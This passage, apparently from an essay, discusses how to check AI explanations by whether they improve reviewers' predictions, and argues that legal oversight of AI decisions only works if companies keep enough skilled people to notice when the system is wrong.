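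Reviewers could test an explanation without examining the system's weights, by checking whether reading it makes them better at predicting what the system will recommend in new cases and what will happen to the chips if the hose is even longer. If their predictions don't improve, they have learned very little from the explanation, however convincing it sounded.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect laws on oversight and auditing to keep some decisions where people can trace them, even if coordination would be cheaper elsewhere. But a company could comply with such a law by having someone approve decisions they no longer understand. For that approval to be a real check, the company would have to keep enough people working on the machines to notice when the AI system is wrong, even if it usually does the job better than they do.
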